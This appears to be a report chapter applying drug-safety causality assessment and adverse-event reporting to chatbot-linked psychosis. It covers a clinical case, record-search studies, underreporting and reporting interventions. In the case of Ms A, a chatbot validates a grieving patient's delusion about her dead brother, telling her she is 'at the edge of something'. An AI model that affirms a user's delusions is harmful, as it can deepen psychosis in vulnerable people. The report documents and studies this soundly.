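Later users of the scale have agreed less often than Naranjo's team did. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators scored 40 cases with Naranjo's scale and reached a kappa of 0.45. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury from drugs, cites a Spanish study of 225 liver cases in which two reviewers using the scale agreed on only 45%. Naranjo's own assessors disagreed most about alternative causes, which are the main difficulty in psychosis. Naranjo and colleagues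 also pointed out that assessors can all agree and still be wrong, because no independent test shows which events a drug caused.

### The case of Ms A

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the best case for trying out both methods, because the patient's doctors had her chat logs as well as her medical history. Ms A was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models and understood how they function, but had never used a chatbot.

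She began using GPT-4o while on call, after 36 hours without sleep. She asked it mundane questions, but also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find". Through another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and pressed it to "unlock" more. It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

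Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors tried three antipsychotics in turn, tapered the venlafaxine and withheld the methylphenidate. The delusions resolved completely, and she went home after seven days. Three months later the delusions returned, and she spent three more days in hospital.

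She stopped using the chatbot and recovered, then started again and relapsed. Other things changed at the same time, so an assessor cannot easily treat this as a natural experiment.

| | Before the first admission | In hospital | Before the second admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, through the night | Stopped, it seems | GPT-5, in long conversations |
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Sedative at bedtime when needed | Little sleep because of air travel |
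| Methylphenidate | 40 mg a day | Withheld | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine | 150 mg a day | Tapered | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Three in turn, ending with cariprazine | Stopped |
| Delusions | Appeared | Resolved | Returned |

Each of the other factors in the table followed the same course as her chatbot use. Sleep loss can trigger mania or psychosis, and stimulants can cause psychosis at ordinary doses. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and her doctors had not ruled out that diagnosis. Her recovery could be due to the antipsychotic alone, and her relapse to stopping it.

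The score depends on how strictly an assessor follows the instructions reproduced in LiverTox. In the table, the first admission is the event being scored and the relapse is the rechallenge.

| Question | Strict | Generous | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | +1 | Published cases exist, but are they conclusive? |
| 2. Timing | +2 | +2 | |
| 3. Improvement after stopping | 0 | +1 | Antipsychotics may explain the recovery |
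| 4. Return on re-exposure | 0 | +2 | Different model, and other causes returned too |
| 5. Other causes | −1 | −1 | |
| 6 to 9. Placebo, blood level, dose, earlier reaction | 0 | 0 | |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | |
| **Total** | **2 (possible)** | **6 (probable)** | |

The strict column fits the instructions better. Under them, improvement that follows treatment of the underlying disease earns no point, and a return of symptoms counts only if it is unequivocal and occurs at a similar dose. For question 1, the instructions require two or more detailed published reports. Several have appeared, including *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), which described AI psychosis together with substance-induced psychosis. But the reports must also be convincing, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concluded that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause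 or worsen psychosis. Counting the transcript as equivalent to a blood level would raise each total by one without changing either category.

Even the 2 points for timing are debatable. Ms A's earliest uses of the chatbot included looking for an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find", so the delusion may have been forming before the chatbot first replied to her.

When a patient takes several suspect drugs, the assessor scores each one separately and blames the one with the highest total. Methylphenidate would score 3 on the strict reading and 6 on the generous one. It scores one point higher than the chatbot on the strict reading only because its label already lists psychosis. A new product can't get that point until cases in other patients have been published, which is a weakness in a method for finding new harms. The scale also doesn't account for how long she had taken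 methylphenidate without becoming psychotic, and Pierre and colleagues don't say when she started it.

Under the WHO system, the case is "possible" because the timing is reasonable but disease or other drugs could also explain the event. A rating of "probable" would require those explanations to be unlikely.

Sleep loss needs more careful thought than either method allows. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk from chatbots builds up over days or weeks, and lists disrupted sleep among the harms that may precede a crisis. If a chatbot keeps someone awake and the lack of sleep makes them psychotic, the chatbot contributed to the psychosis. Ms A had already been awake for 36 hours because of work when she first opened the app, but she spent the next sleepless night talking to it. An assessor who deducts a point for "sleep deprivation" as an alternative cause counts both periods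 as evidence against the chatbot's involvement, even though it may have contributed to the second.

Neither method readily accommodates the most informative evidence, which is the wording of the logs. An assessor can't tell from a delusion which pill a patient took, but can read in a chat log who raised an idea first and who developed it. Ms A brought up her brother, and the chatbot first discouraged her and then supplied material that made the idea more believable. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that the chatbot had played "a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions, a more active one than a television plays when a patient thinks the newsreader is addressing him. They also reported that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and that Ms A found the newer model "much harder to manipulate". This makes it more plausible that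 she would have become ill anyway, at least the second time.

### Two searches of health records

Ms A's case alone can't show whether she was typical. Two research groups have searched the records of large psychiatric services for similar patients, and both had to judge the chatbot's role from clinicians' notes.

In the Danish study, Olsen and colleagues searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two assessors independently read the notes for any sign that chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged the use potentially harmful in 38 patients. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that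 looked constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

"Potentially contributed" is about as demanding as the WHO's "possible". Under their instructions, the assessors also counted cases in which the chatbot was the object of a delusion, so some of the 11 patients may have had delusions about a chatbot that did nothing to encourage them. Nobody could know how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* accordingly states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, still thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

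The American study, by Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there since December 2022. According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then kept the 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read these patients' notes and classified 28 as having AI psychosis, 17 as having neutral interactions with AI, and 28 as having delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot. The Vanderbilt figure for AI psychosis leaves out this last group, so it is narrower than the Danish figure and hard to compare with it.

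The raters then assigned the chatbot in each case one of four roles, which they had fixed in advance. Harvard Gazette describes a typology by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous with the same four roles, and Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* summarises the definitions. A catalyst brings on new symptoms in someone who was healthy, while an amplifier worsens existing or emerging symptoms. A co-author develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. The chatbot is an object when the delusion is about it.

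*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of the 28 cases, an object in 21%, and only rarely a catalyst. Those percentages correspond to 18 and 6 patients, which leaves 4 for the remaining two roles together. The rating system has no clinical validation, and all the patients came from one medical centre.

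The claim that chatbots are "rarely a catalyst" calls for particular caution. To call a chatbot a catalyst, a rater needs evidence that the patient was well beforehand, and a hospital note written during a crisis may contain very little about that. A rater who finds any mention of earlier odd behaviour will choose "amplifier". Ms A's case shows how hard it can be to choose between the categories. She had no history of psychosis, which suggests a catalyst. But she described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking" and brought the idea about her brother to the chatbot herself, which suggests an amplifier. Someone reading the logs could also make a fair case for "co-author".

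Roles such as "amplifier" describe how a chatbot contributed, assuming that it did, whereas WHO categories such as "possible" describe how confident the assessor is that it contributed. An assessor could use both and record Ms A's chatbot as a "possible amplifier", which is more informative than either word alone.

### Whether the illness came first

Among the Vanderbilt patients, 61% of those with AI psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. Chatbots making healthy people ill could explain this difference, but so could people using chatbots heavily because they are already becoming ill, and the data fit both explanations about equally well. A first episode often follows weeks or months in which the person sleeps badly, avoids friends and senses that ordinary events have a hidden meaning. Someone in that state has a lot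 of questions, and a chatbot will discuss them at any hour, so heavy use could start after the illness began but before it was diagnosed.

This is reverse causation, a familiar problem in drug epidemiology. People with an undiagnosed stomach cancer take antacids for the pain, and a careless study then finds that antacid users get more stomach cancer. Question 2 of the Naranjo scale doesn't rule this out, because the assessor usually knows when the patient reached hospital but can only guess when the illness started. A dose relationship doesn't rule it out either, since people who are getting worse may use the chatbot more.

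Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a patient whose psychosis began before he was spending most evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot didn't start the illness. The 19-year-old man believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. After six weeks he had improved little, and his parents reported that he was increasingly secretive. He had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot.

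Sceptics add that chatbots are only the latest technology to appear in delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* takes this view, but concedes that a system that replies fluently is new and can seem authoritative or personal.

A product can do harm without starting the disease. Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, can provoke a dangerous attack in someone who already has asthma, and a doctor should still report the attack as an adverse reaction. Likewise, a chatbot that turns a vague suspicion into a fixed belief, or persuades a patient that his medication is poison, has contributed to an adverse event even if he was already ill. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the underlying condition worse. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers,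 told Psychiatric News that patients in the early stages are vulnerable because "they are hungry for answers". On this account, reverse causation is part of the explanation for the harm, because the people most drawn to long conversations with a chatbot are also the most vulnerable to harm from its agreement.

The reply holds only if the chatbot did make the illness worse, and that needs evidence too. Psychosis often worsens on its own. In the case of the 19-year-old, the chatbot may have undermined his treatment, or he may have turned to it because the treatment was failing. The title of an article by López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, suggests one source of evidence. An assessor with a dated transcript could check whether the belief was already fully formed in the first message, whether the chatbot introduced anything that the patient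 later repeated as fact, and whether he acted on it. Old text messages to friends could show how he was thinking before he started using the chatbot.

Clinicians may sometimes reasonably conclude that the chatbot was a minor factor. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of the psychosis, but listed it among several interacting factors that had affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state. Such a case could still justify a report, because a product doesn't have to be the sole or even the main cause of an adverse reaction.

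### Why a reporter needs only a suspicion

Drug safety doesn't require reporters to do all of this, which would be too much work for a psychiatrist on a night shift. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* cites the international definition of an adverse reaction, which requires at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. The reporter supplies the suspicion and the facts, and assessors grade the case afterwards.

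Even trained assessors seldom rate the link between a drug and an event as more than "possible". In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), experts used the Naranjo scale to score 1,562 drug-event pairs from a sample of US reports from early 2025. They rated 867 doubtful, 685 possible, 10 probable and none definite, so if doctors had reported only the cases they could prove, the database would be almost empty. Strong evidence is scarce partly because doctors have good reason not to give a patient a drug again after it seems to have harmed them. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive rechallenge, meaning the harm recurred when the drug was given again, in only 0.4%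 of the US drug cases from 2024.

Under the strict scoring, a rule that chatbot reports must reach "probable" would have excluded Ms A because she took a stimulant, had not slept, and received prompt treatment. These facts are weak evidence about whether the chatbot contributed. Most people who become psychotic have at least one other risk factor, and no responsible doctor would withhold treatment to see whether deleting an app was enough. Regulators address this problem by comparing many patients, some of whom took no stimulants and some of whom slept normally, but they can't do this if doctors have already discarded the ambiguous cases.

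A clinician still needs some basis for suspecting the chatbot, and finding ChatGPT on a patient's phone is not enough, because so many people now use chatbots. There are better grounds if the delusion repeats things the chatbot wrote, if the symptoms worsened over a period of intense use, or if the family noticed the change and blamed it on the conversations. A clinician who thinks the illness came first should still report the case and say so in the report.

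### Language models as assessors

The FDA's drug database took in more than two million reports in 2025, far more than experts can assess one at a time, and several groups have tested whether language models can help. Ha and colleagues gave four models from OpenAI and Google 337 pairings of a drug with an event and asked for the WHO category. The best kappa against a panel of experts was 0.64, which is respectable given that the experts' agreement with one another was 0.76. But one of the leading set-ups had an F1 score of only 0.29 on "possible", compared with 0.79 or more on "certain", "probable" and "unlikely" (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false ones). The weakness on "possible" matters most here because a case like Ms A's belongs in that category. Ha's team concluded that the models could help to sort reports but were not suitable for making decisions independently.

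Lopez and colleagues divided the Naranjo questions among four AI agents, which searched the literature, checked drug labels and drafted the reasoning. A human assessor then assigned the scores. The final categories matched those of the experts in 79% of pairings. Agreement was lowest on alternative causes (kappa 0.27), the question on which Naranjo's assessors also disagreed most in 1981. The system's rules pose a problem for chatbot cases because they class every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom, which counts against the point for objective evidence. Ms A's agitation and pressured speech might therefore not earn that point, even though hospital staff observed them.

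In a third test, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's assessments of 723 cases with those of experts. The model chose the same Naranjo category as the experts 45% of the time. Adjusting its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, raised this to 72%. But the adjustment relied on comparing the model's answers with the experts', and a centre handling a new report would have no expert answer to use.

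OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may well do better on the same tests, but a better model would not supply information missing from the reports. In Heckmann's sample, experts scored the timing question 0 in 99% of cases because the treatment dates were missing, while GPT-5.2 often gave the full 2 points after inferring the sequence from context. A model could make the same guess about a chatbot report without dates, where the sequence is what is in dispute. A developer would also have a conflict of interest if it used its own model to judge whether that model had harmed someone.

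## Why clinicians do not report, and what makes them report more

Assessors can only judge cases that somebody reports, and doctors report only a small minority of adverse drug reactions. This underreporting would probably be worse for chatbots, because a doctor usually knows which drugs a patient takes but may not know that the patient talks to a chatbot.

### How much goes unreported

To measure underreporting, researchers need a second count of the same harms that doesn't depend on voluntary reports. They might read every chart on a ward, or send a questionnaire to every doctor who has prescribed a new drug, and then check how many of the reactions had reached the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%.

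That spread is as important as the median when interpreting a count of reports. If 82% of reactions go unreported, ten reports represent about 56 reactions, and if 98% go unreported, they represent 500. A regulator therefore can't multiply every count by a standard factor to get the true number.

Doctors seem to report serious drug reactions a little more reliably than others, though not everywhere. In the general practice studies that compared the two, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, against 80% of the more serious or severe ones. In hospital studies, the median for the more serious or severe reactions was still 95%. Across 19 studies that each looked at one serious reaction to one drug, it was 85%.

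Later figures vary just as much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a 2022 review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. But in an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at a single centre, staff had reported 71.6% of the cases, so some hospitals evidently do far better than the median.

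The evidence on devices is thinner and older. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that the FDA received reports of fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals. A few years later, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

No such figure can exist for chatbots until clinicians have somewhere to report harms. A search of health records like the Danish one could then provide the second count, though it would be incomplete.

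### The reasons clinicians give

In 1976 William Inman, a doctor who had helped to run the Yellow Card scheme, proposed a list of reasons doctors don't report. It became known as the "seven deadly sins", though most versions now have more than seven because later researchers added to it. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023), García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues sorted the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries under an expanded version of the list.

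| Reason | What it means | Studies citing it | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Doesn't know what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | No time, no interest, or keeps putting it off | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believes that only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fears looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity | Thinks nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
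| No form | Can't find a form when it is needed | 34% | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fears a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Thinks one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |
| Money | Thinks reporting should be paid work | 22% | 22% |
| No duty | Doesn't see reporting as part of the job | 18% | 21% |
| No feedback | Heard nothing after an earlier report | 9% | 29% |
| Ambition | Wants to publish the cases first | 3% | 16% |

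The last column is a better guide to clinicians' own reasons than the share of studies citing each reason, which depends partly on what researchers thought to ask. In the last column, lack of a form is almost level with ignorance. Lack of feedback also scores fairly high, although only six studies mentioned it.

Most of this evidence comes from surveys in which clinicians explained their own behaviour, and it is easier to answer "I had no time" than "I forgot". Only three of the 65 studies compared people who had reported with people who had not. Response rates ranged from 16% to 100%, and no study described the people who didn't respond. Still, the same team's 2009 review of 45 studies also found that knowledge and attitudes mattered most, and personal characteristics such as age and sex had little influence in either review. Not knowing how to report is a basic obstacle in some countries.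 *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that about a third of health professionals there did not know how.

Several of these reasons would probably be stronger for chatbots. Insecurity is the clearest example, because a strict assessor would rate the chatbot's role in Ms A's case as only "possible", even though her doctors had her full chat logs. Ambition may matter more than the table suggests, because a psychiatrist can still publish a single striking case while the subject is new. Worry about confidentiality, which came up in only six studies, could also be stronger when the main evidence is a private conversation.

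### What British professionals think about mental health apps

The study closest to the problem of reporting chatbot harms comes from Britain, where the research firm Woodnewton worked with the MHRA to find out how people would recognise and report harm from digital mental health technology, such as therapy apps, mood trackers and self-diagnosis tools. *Digital Mental Health Technology* (Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, 2025) describes discussions with 131 adults in 24 focus groups, 39 teenagers in six more, and 30 professionals, mostly in individual interviews. About 14 of the professionals worked in health care, including three GPs, three mental health nurses and one psychiatrist. Most of the others were social workers or school staff.

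The researchers used a four-step model of reporting. A person has to understand that the product can do harm, recognise harm in a particular case, know how to report it, and feel confident and motivated enough to do so.

Many of the professionals had not taken the first step. They were much more worried about social media than about mental health apps, which they thought had mild effects. One GP remarked, "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems." A mental health nurse expected that anyone distressed by an app would simply stop using it. That is plausible for a meditation app, but a patient whose chatbot agrees with his delusion may enjoy the conversations more as he gets worse. However, one nurse said that an app could play into the delusions of someone with psychosis, and the psychiatrist had met children who used ChatGPT to create a friend.

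Members of the public thought they would struggle to tell whether an app had harmed them, since mental health goes up and down for many reasons. They trusted health professionals more to notice harm. But most would tell a professional about a bad experience only if that professional had recommended the app. Few patients start using ChatGPT on a clinician's advice, so many would probably never mention a bad experience with it.

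The findings are most striking at the third step. Most of the health professionals knew about the Yellow Card scheme, and some had used it for medicines or, more rarely, for devices. But nobody in the study, professional or otherwise, thought of using it to report digital products until the researchers raised it. The front page of the scheme's website did not indicate that it accepted such reports. Most professionals said they would take a concern to a colleague or manager, and one GP predicted "a confused discussion". Better publicity would only partly solve this for chatbots, because the law limits which software the scheme covers.

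Motivation, the fourth step, depended largely on time. One psychological wellbeing practitioner felt a moral duty to report but admitted that they probably wouldn't, because they were too busy to email a company about an app. Most professionals were also satisfied once their own team had dealt with the problem. For example, one practitioner had a young client who used an app to track her days without self-harm. The app's chat rooms contained images of self-harm, so the practitioner suggested that she delete it. This may well have been the right advice for the client, but it does not protect the app's other users unless somebody also reports the problem. A Yellow Card report brings the patient no treatment or compensation, and Humphreys and colleagues compare filing one to giving blood.

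The professionals wanted a reporting button inside each app because they thought people wouldn't look for a separate website. This would suit patients better than clinicians, who rarely have the patient's app in front of them. The equivalent for clinicians is a form inside the health record.

The study is limited as evidence about chatbots because participants mainly discussed mental health apps, and general-purpose chatbots came up only in passing. It was also qualitative, so it can show what kinds of view exist but not how common they are, and "most health professionals" means most of about 14 people. The study included only one psychiatrist, who can't represent the profession. It dates from November 2025, and awareness of chatbot harms has probably risen since.

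### Patients whom nobody asks

A doctor who suspects that a drug caused harm can check the patient's drug chart, but no chart lists chatbots. Clinicians find out about chatbot use if the patient or a relative mentions it, or if somebody asks. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* that psychiatrists routinely ask about alcohol, drugs, sleep and social media, but most interview guides predate the spread of chatbots. They don't measure how often clinicians ask about AI. In the Danish study, only about 0.2% of patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot, although far more must have used one by mid-2025, which hints that clinicians seldom ask.

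AWARE is a memory aid for asking. Its letters stand for five topics.

| Topic | What the clinician asks about | What might cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which tools, how often, and what private information the patient shares | Very heavy use, or health documents uploaded without much thought |
| Why | What the patient gets from AI that other people don't provide | Use in place of human company |
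| Attachment | Whether the patient feels understood, and what happens when AI is unavailable | Emotional reliance |
| Reality and risk | Whether AI has changed beliefs or treatment decisions, or come up in a suicidal crisis | Reinforced delusions, stopped medication |
| Effect on functioning | Changes in sleep, work and relationships | Withdrawal, lost sleep |

Hudon and colleagues show how to write a more useful note than "Uses ChatGPT," which gives the next reader almost no information. Their example records one to two hours of use a day for emotional support, no preference for AI over people, no AI-related change in important beliefs, and less trouble with anxiety. A colleague could use these details months later to see whether things had changed.

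The framework is a proposal based on a reading of the literature, and nobody has tested whether clinicians who use it find more cases. It is intended for teaching and for patients whose AI use seems relevant, and is not meant to be used in full with every patient. But clinicians often can't tell whether AI use is relevant until they ask. The framework's nearly 30 sample questions are too many for a busy emergency department, and none of them covers when heavy use began, which an assessor would need to know. A single routine question on admission, such as whether the patient has been talking to an AI chatbot and what about, would probably find most of the cases worth a longer conversation.

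Many clinicians can describe such a case when asked. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report from January 26, 2026, for which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, including some with no history of mental illness. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and judged that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. Some clinicians compared patients' chatbot use to an addiction. They also described benefits, such as practising social skills or talking ideas through without being judged.

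We can't calculate a rate from these accounts, because the newspaper's total doesn't show how many clinicians had no such patients, and press attention affects who comes forward. One of the cases closely resembles Ms A's and may be the same one. But the accounts suggest that these clinicians had already taken the first two of Woodnewton's steps. They knew chatbots could do harm and had recognised it in their own patients. They were also willing to talk when a reporter gave them the chance.

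### An invented example: 1,000 cases and 9 reports

Small losses at each step add up quickly, as an invented example shows. None of the percentages below comes from a study.

| Step | Share who get through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot contributed to the harm | | 1,000 |
| Clinician asks about chatbot use | 30% | 300 |
| Clinician links the harm to the chatbot | 50% | 150 |
| Clinician knows where to report | 20% | 30 |
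| Clinician files a report | 30% | 9 |

The underreporting rate here is 99.1%, even though no single step looks hopeless. Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of reports, but some steps have more room for improvement than others. If every clinician knew where to report and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 9 reports to 45. If instead every clinician asked about chatbots, it would rise to 30. Moderate gains at several steps would help more than perfecting one. Raising the shares to 60% for asking, 80% for knowing where to report and 50% for filing would produce 120 reports.

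The nine reports would also be an unrepresentative sample, because surgeons have less reason than psychiatrists to ask about chatbots. If surgeons asked 1% of the time and the other percentages stayed the same, 1,000 cases of delayed care would produce 0.3 reports on average, so the scheme might well receive none. A reviewer could then easily conclude that chatbots cause psychosis but never delay treatment.

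### What has raised reporting

Researchers have tested several ways to get doctors and pharmacists to report more, but only for harms from drugs. The best evidence is for a short teaching session. In *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006) describe a cluster-randomised trial among public health service doctors in northern Portugal. They randomised doctors by area so that colleagues wouldn't pass the training on to the comparison group. They assigned 1,388 doctors to outreach visits between March and July 2004 and followed them for 13 to 16 months. The Pink Sheet Daily's *Adverse Event Reporting Jumps Following Physician Education* (2006) described a tenfold increase in reporting among hospital doctors who attended the hour-long lecture.

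Later trials found smaller gains. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The table shows the change in the total number of reports, where 1 means no change. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range where the true figure could plausibly lie.

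| Method | Type of study | Change in reports | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching session, reminder card and form | Five cluster-randomised trials | × 3.00 (1.53 to 5.90) | Low |
| Letters or emails | Two randomised trials | × 1.28 (0.42 to 3.91) | Very low |
| Hospital discharge form with questions about drug reactions | One randomised trial | × 2.06 (1.11 to 3.83) | Low |
| Link in the electronic record, or forms in bulletins and prescription pads | Two before-and-after studies | × 1.95 (1.33 to 2.85) | Very low |
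| Payment, with fines or teaching | Two before-and-after studies | × 4.29 (0.32 to 56.76) | Very low |
| Payment plus government rules | One before-and-after study | × 1.43 (0.54 to 3.79) | Very low |
| Pharmacist looking for cases on the ward | One non-randomised study | × 11.07 (6.24 to 21.38) | Very low |

The sessions lasted 30 to 60 minutes, in person or by telephone. *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal*, one of the five trials, reached 261 pharmacists by telephone and 103 through workshops, so trainers need not travel to every clinic. On the review's illustrative figures, reports from 1,000 practitioners would rise from 80 to 240 a year.

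The content of the reports also seems to have improved. Reports of unexpected reactions rose 4.7-fold and reports about new drugs rose 8.7-fold, and these are the most useful kinds for a scheme covering a new product. None of the 15 studies counted false reports, though, so the training may have increased those too.

The five trials are not fully independent. All took place in northern Portugal or Spain, Maria Teresa Herdeiro was an author of at least four, and one re-randomised groups already trained in another. Their results also differed widely. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, a meta-analysis that also pooled five trials, gives an odds ratio of 4.74 for all reports, with similar variation between studies. It seems safe to say that teaching works, but the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, a summary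 for American family doctors, states that the barriers to reporting are likely to be much the same in US primary care.

The gains from training also fade. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several studies in which reporting rose and then declined, and they recommend repeating the sessions. In *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, a 2009 study of doctors who practise complementary medicine, face-to-face training raised reporting only temporarily. This is compatible with a threefold gain over 13 to 16 months, because a large early rise can keep the total high after the effect has begun to fade. For chatbots, regular sessions would also allow trainers to update their examples, which may be out of date after a year because the products change so often.

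Letters and emails are cheaper, but the two Swedish trials that tested them were too small to show whether they increase reporting. If a professional body only emailed its members about a new form for reporting chatbot harms, reporting would probably not increase much.

Putting the form where clinicians already work has somewhat better support. In the trial of the discharge form, staff answered questions about drug reactions on paperwork they had to complete anyway, and reports roughly doubled. The evidence for links in electronic records is weaker because those studies compared reporting before and after the change with no comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise. After two years, reports were still 1.8 times the expected number. A psychiatric admission form with one question about chatbots and a link to the reporting form would combine both approaches and prompt clinicians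 to ask about chatbot use.

Studies of paying clinicians to report are hard to interpret. A Chinese hospital offered doctors a bonus of 1% of salary for reporting and fined them twice as much for missing a reaction. A Spanish hospital combined a similar bonus with meetings twice a year and reminder cards. The pooled estimate is a fourfold rise in reporting, but the interval runs from a two-thirds fall to a 57-fold rise. In a third study, reporting rose sevenfold within a year after hospital pharmacists were offered rewards, including a day's leave and an employee-of-the-month award. Payment could also encourage staff to report trivial events for the bonus, and that risk is larger for chatbots because almost any patient may use one.

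Evidence on legal duties is weaker still. Only one study in the review tested a legal duty. It examined government rules on reporting reactions to antimicrobial drugs, which were added to the Chinese hospital's payments. Reports were 1.43 times the expected number after one year and 1.02 times after two, but the intervals were wide enough to include both a large rise and a large fall. A duty might prompt reports from clinicians who don't see reporting as their job, but it can't prompt one from a clinician who never asked the patient about chatbot use.

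No study in the review tested feedback to reporters on its own. The evidence for it comes from surveys and from comments such as that of a Woodnewton participant, who called the Yellow Card website "a black box" and wondered whether anyone would reply. An acknowledgement that also tells the reporting psychiatrist how many similar cases the scheme has received would cost little, and researchers could easily test its effect by randomising which reporters receive it.

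The largest increase came in the study of ward pharmacists, where a clinical pharmacist looked for events by joining the daily rounds, interviewing patients and reading their charts, and also encouraged staff to report. Recorded adverse drug events rose from 1.4 to 15.5 per 1,000 patient-days. The study was small and not randomised, and part of the rise came from events the pharmacist found personally.

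A psychiatric service could copy this by giving one nurse or pharmacist the job of asking new patients about chatbots and filing the reports. In the invented example, if that person asked 90% of patients, recognised half the cases, as before, and reported all of those, 1,000 cases would produce 450 reports instead of 9. The service would have to pay for the post, so a few hospitals could try it first and compare their reports with those from hospitals that rely on voluntary reporting.

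## What a report needs to contain

Drug regulators accept reports that contain very little information, though they learn far more from detailed ones. A form for chatbot harms could work the same way, with a minimum set of required fields that any clinician can complete and optional fields for the further facts that assessors need.

### The four elements of a valid report

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on shared standards. Its *Implementation Guide for Electronic Transmission of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* (2016) defines E2B(R3), the format companies use to send drug safety reports to regulators. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. A single detail such as age, sex or initials is enough to make a patient identifiable, and the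 patient can also be the reporter.

These elements carry over to chatbots almost unchanged. A remark that "people are going mad from these apps" would not qualify as a report, because it doesn't identify a patient. The product is the hardest element to establish, since a patient may know only that he talked to "the AI on my phone". ICH's rule for drug names would help, because it requires the name the reporter used and leaves the standard product code optional.

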